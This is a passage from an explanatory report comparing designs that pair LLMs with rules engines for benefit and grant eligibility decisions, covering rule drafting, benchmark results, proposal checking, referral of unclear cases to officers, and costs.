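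For the five-document review, the LLM alone was always right, cost 0.28 cents per case against 0.72 for the hybrid, and took a third of the time. In the long conversations, the costs were about equal once the researchers included suppliers' discount for repeated input. So for a short set of rules and clear documents, accuracy and running cost give little reason to prefer the hybrid. The case for it depends on whether the system needs a derivation trace or a guarantee about how the rules combine.

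### The model drafts rules and people adopt them

An LLM can also draft rules before any application arrives. Suppose the board decides that firms displaced by a flood need only 12 months of trading. The LLM receives that sentence and the list of available fields, and drafts a rule. A checker confirms that the draft is in the rule language and draws only permitted conclusions, then runs it on test cases that the LLM has not seen. If the draft fails, the LLM gets the checker's message and tries again, up to a fixed limit. A person then decides whether to adopt the rule.

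The LLM takes no part in decisions on individual applications, so it adds no extraction errors, though the clerk who fills in the fields can still make them. The new risk is that the draft rule might contain a specification error, such as requiring more than 12 months instead of at least 12. This error would go undetected unless a test case had exactly 12 months.

A mistaken exception can be harder to notice. If an LLM redrafted the eligibility rules so that a large request cancelled the award as well as the age exception, the rules would be wrong for only two of the sixteen combinations of conditions. A tester who tried eight combinations at random would have a 23% chance of missing both. Testing all sixteen would expose the mistake if someone had worked out the right answers from the policy. If the same LLM wrote the answers, it could repeat its misreading in the test.

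In FrameX, an LLM drafted a rule from one policy sentence in five separate runs. All five rules gave the right answer on six hidden cases, and only two needed a repair first, but the task was very easy. In a larger experiment with 36 drafts for 12 policies, the LLM repaired 14 of 15 faulty drafts within two attempts when the checker's message specified the correction, and 8 of 15 when the message only reported a syntax error.

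A second LLM is a poor substitute for these checks. In sets of 64 rules, LLM reviewers found a planted unreachable rule in only two or three cases out of ten. Static checks found every structural fault. Neither method can confirm that a rule matches the policy's intent, so a person who understands the policy still has to read the draft.

### Generated programs for tax, baggage and housing rules

DeonticBench is a much harder test of drafting. Its 6,232 problems cover US tax, airline baggage, immigration appeals and housing law. Dou and colleagues compared direct LLM answers with the answers produced by programs in Prolog, the language used in the British Nationality Act project. In the Prolog settings, the LLM translated both the rules and the facts of each case into a program, which an ordinary interpreter then ran.

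The table shows results on the hard subsets. Each cell gives the score for direct answers, then for Prolog without worked examples, then for Prolog with them. The first two rows are percentages of correct answers. The last two are F1 scores averaged over the two possible answers.

| Problems | GPT-5.1 | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed (35) | 16 / 44 / 33 | 34 / 44 / 15 | 41 / 22 / 22 |
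| Baggage fees (80) | 28 / 40 / 52 | 38 / 19 / 91 | 6 / 6 / 86 |
| Claims about tax (30) | 54 / 20 / 29 | 60 / 32 / 30 | 70 / 44 / 29 |
| Housing law (78) | 18 / 41 / 47 | 21 / 40 / 43 | 32 / 45 / 43 |

Prolog with worked examples beat direct answers on baggage fees for all eight general models tested, probably because a fee calculation has many small steps that a program can carry out exactly. Direct answers were better on true-or-false claims about tax for seven of the eight. The subsets are small, and many scores have a margin of error of 15 points or more, so only the large differences are reliable. None of the models is current in late 2026.

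Dou and colleagues also sorted the errors on problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed at every attempt. In housing law, at least 93% of the faulty programs applied the wrong rule, which is a specification error. For the amount of tax owed, extraction errors, such as the wrong filing status, were the most common, making up 42% of the errors with worked examples and 52% without. With worked examples, all the baggage errors were numerical. An organisation could use such a breakdown to decide whether to focus its checking on the rules or on the facts.

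Generated programs left more problems unanswered than direct prompting did, because some would not run, but they produced fewer wrong answers. In a benefits system, a program that fails to run is less serious than a wrong answer, because the software can detect the failure and send the case to a person.

These scores don't measure how good an organisation's adopted rules would be, because the LLM wrote a new program for every case and nobody reviewed it. An organisation would write its rules once and test them before use. The results show how unsafe it would be to skip that review. Even a correct result doesn't prove that a program is right, since one DeonticBench program reached the correct result through two errors that cancelled out.

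Earlier work on tax was more encouraging. Dou and colleagues cite *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) as evidence that adding a Prolog solver improves LLMs' reasoning about statutes. The tax problems that DeonticBench adapted came with the statute already written in Prolog, so models only had to supply the facts, whereas in DeonticBench they also had to write the rules.

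Researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center tried using LLMs to draft rules from real benefits policy. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes four experiments with seven US states' rules for Medicaid and SNAP, the food assistance programme. They asked chatbots about eligibility, gave an LLM the policy documents, had it fill in a template for rules, and finally had it generate software. They used ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o, all now well out of date.

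According to *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, Digital Government Hub's summary of the findings, the drafts were better when the prompts were detailed and the policy logic was simple. Templates and retrieved policy text also helped. The chatbots' answers were mixed and sometimes confidently wrong, and the team concluded that people must review the output. The method worked best on simple policies, but programmers need the least help with those because they take the least work to encode by hand. Newer models may have changed this.

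### The model proposes and the rules accept or refuse

Letting an LLM propose a decision makes little sense for the grant scheme as it stands. To check a proposed "grant", the engine would need the same facts and scores it needs to reach the decision itself, and G1 to G8 allow only one result.

The design is useful when the rules limit the outcome without determining it. Suppose the board allows grants between 10,000 and the amount requested. The LLM reads the business plan and proposes 45,000. The engine checks that the applicant is eligible, that their total is at least 6.0, and that the costs in the budget cover the proposed grant. If the budget lists only 38,000 of costs, the engine rejects the proposal and returns the reason, and the LLM can propose 38,000 instead. After three rejections, the case goes to a person.

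In this example the rules reject a grant that exceeds the budget, but they can't establish whether 38,000 is a sensible amount. They also check only the facts they receive. If the LLM that proposes the grant also extracted the budget, one misreading could produce both a wrong proposal and a wrong budget figure that supports it.

Specification errors now include missing rules. If nobody has written a rule against funding the same project twice, the engine will accept a second grant for it. One-sided checks are another danger. An organisation worried about fraud might check only proposals to pay and so miss wrongful refusals, which made up most of the models' errors in the spacecraft tests in March 2026.

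The same problem affects a stricter arrangement that Handschuh and colleagues call a "fail-safe union". Several sources each give a verdict, and the system adopts the most cautious one. This suits a bank that can hold a suspicious payment for a day. Handschuh and colleagues advise against it when the stricter outcome is itself harmful, as it is when an eligible founder is refused. Each added source would also add false alarms.

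There is no good measurement of the proposal design for eligibility decisions. FrameX has only a demonstration, in which the rules let an admissions assistant look up a university's requirements but block it from sending an offer. The best figure comes from planning. Handschuh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kambhampati and others in which feedback from an exact checker raised the share of workable plans in one domain from about 12% to 82%. Planning is a different kind of task, because a planning problem usually has many acceptable answers, while an eligibility decision has one right answer.

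### The rules settle clear cases and pass on the others

The application from the joint founders aged 26 and 41 is a natural one for the rules engine to hand on. The organisation could add a rule that sets eligibility to "unknown" when the founders' ages fall on both sides of 30 and no other route applies. The LLM would then read the whole file and write an assessment, and an officer would make the decision. The engine would decide every other application. In FrameX, the LLM's assessment is only a note for the officer.

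Letting the LLM decide these cases instead would save staff time, but the organisation would then be relying on the LLM alone for the least settled cases, which have no agreed right answer to test it against. If officers decide them and keep reaching the same result, the board can adopt that result as policy and have an LLM draft the rule. The share of unclear cases should then shrink.

The system should use the rules to determine when to pass on a case, for example when a fact is missing or facts conflict. Handschuh and colleagues advise against using the LLM's confidence for this, since an LLM can be confident and wrong.

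The test is itself a rule and can contain a specification error. Robodebt treated a recipient's silence as enough to settle a case, when silence should have made the case unclear. If that error had been corrected and 60% of people had not replied, as the pilots suggested, about 520,000 of the 866,857 discrepancies would have gone to compliance officers, who would have needed 26 years to review them at their old pace. The design works only if the organisation has the capacity to decide the cases that the system refers to its staff.

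Extraction errors can hide an unclear case. If an application has several founders but the form has room for only one, the clerk enters one founder's details and the engine has no basis for passing the case on. The organisation would have to add a field for the number of founders, or have an LLM read every application for anything the form leaves out.

A hybrid system's accuracy can depend on whether the model or the rules prevail when they disagree. Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, describes a maintenance system that reads a rice mill's repair records, mostly using rules, and suggests why machines keep failing. In an early version, the LLM could override the rules, and the share of correct diagnoses fell from 82.1% to 75.0%.

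Correct answers fell from 23 to 21 out of 28, which could easily be chance. The LLM's misclassification of repairs is better evidence that it did worse than the rules. Many repairs of real breakdowns were labelled "preventive", and the LLM often took the label literally and classed them as planned work. This removed 99 failures from the records used for diagnosis. Working alone, the LLM identified the type of failure correctly in 55.4% of cases, compared with 88.9% for the rules.

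Raj then used the LLM as a second reader. It could fill certain fields that the rules had left empty. Where the two disagreed, the system kept the rules' value and moved the record up a queue for human review. Accuracy returned to 82.1% on diagnosis, and rose from 93.0% to 95.0% on the repair action and from 59.7% to 61.1% on symptoms.

The comparison gives the rules an advantage, because the same program generated the 400 work orders and their correct answers, and Raj wrote the rules' vocabulary alongside that program. Real records would contain abbreviations that the rules don't cover. The study also tested only one LLM, gpt-oss-120b, at low reasoning effort. A stronger model reading real handwriting might be more accurate than the rules on some fields, but an organisation should measure accuracy field by field before letting the model override them.

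### Running costs, authoring and upkeep

A rules engine is far cheaper and faster per decision than an LLM, but an LLM is cheap and fast enough for many schemes. Simpson and colleagues put GPT-5.4 at about two cents and two to five seconds per case, compared with almost nothing and under a millisecond for their engine. At that price, an LLM would decide 20,000 grant applications for about $400, and an applicant who expects a letter in a few weeks won't notice five seconds. Speed matters more for a card payment, or for an online form that recalculates eligibility after every answer.

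Adding a rules engine doesn't remove the cost of the LLM if the LLM still has to extract the facts. For the 100 agreements, extraction had a one-time cost of 43.6 cents, while the LLM alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so the hybrid became cheaper after about 37 questions. A company may query its contracts often enough to recover the extraction cost, sometimes hundreds of times, but a grant scheme may not, because it usually decides each application once.

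With drafting, the organisation pays for LLM calls only when the policy changes, however many people apply. With handing on, staff time is likely to be the main cost. If officers spent 15 minutes on each of 2,000 applications a year (10% of 20,000), the work would take 500 hours.

Writing and checking the rules is also mostly a staff cost. Simpson and colleagues say writing rules is the bottleneck in their system, even though an LLM drafts them, and they rely on specialists to define the test cases. Handschuh and colleagues expect LLM drafting to make rules cheap to write, leaving checking as the main expense.

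An LLM-only design doesn't require anyone to write formal rules, but it still needs checking. Confirming an error rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 test cases, which would cost around $60 to run at two cents each. Working out the correct answers by hand, at five minutes each, would take 250 hours, and some would need revising whenever the policy changed.

A rules engine could produce those answers in seconds, and they would be correct except where the rules were specified wrongly. But an organisation that kept an engine up to date just to test its LLM would still pay for the upkeep it had hoped to avoid, and it could instead use the engine to make the decisions that exact rules cover.

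The designs also differ in how often they need retesting. If an LLM only drafts rules, an unannounced model update can't change the rules already adopted, so the system needs new tests only when the rules or the software change. If an LLM extracts facts or assesses unclear cases, the organisation has to keep testing that part. Extraction is easier to test than whole decisions, because a clerk can check each date or amount without knowing the scheme's exceptions.

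Using an LLM to draft rules could save the most time in a system like XCON, where about 60 rules changed every week. If writing and checking each change took a specialist four hours, the work would take 240 hours a week, or about six full-time jobs. An LLM that halved the time would reduce that to three jobs, and those three people would still be checking that each rule matched the products.
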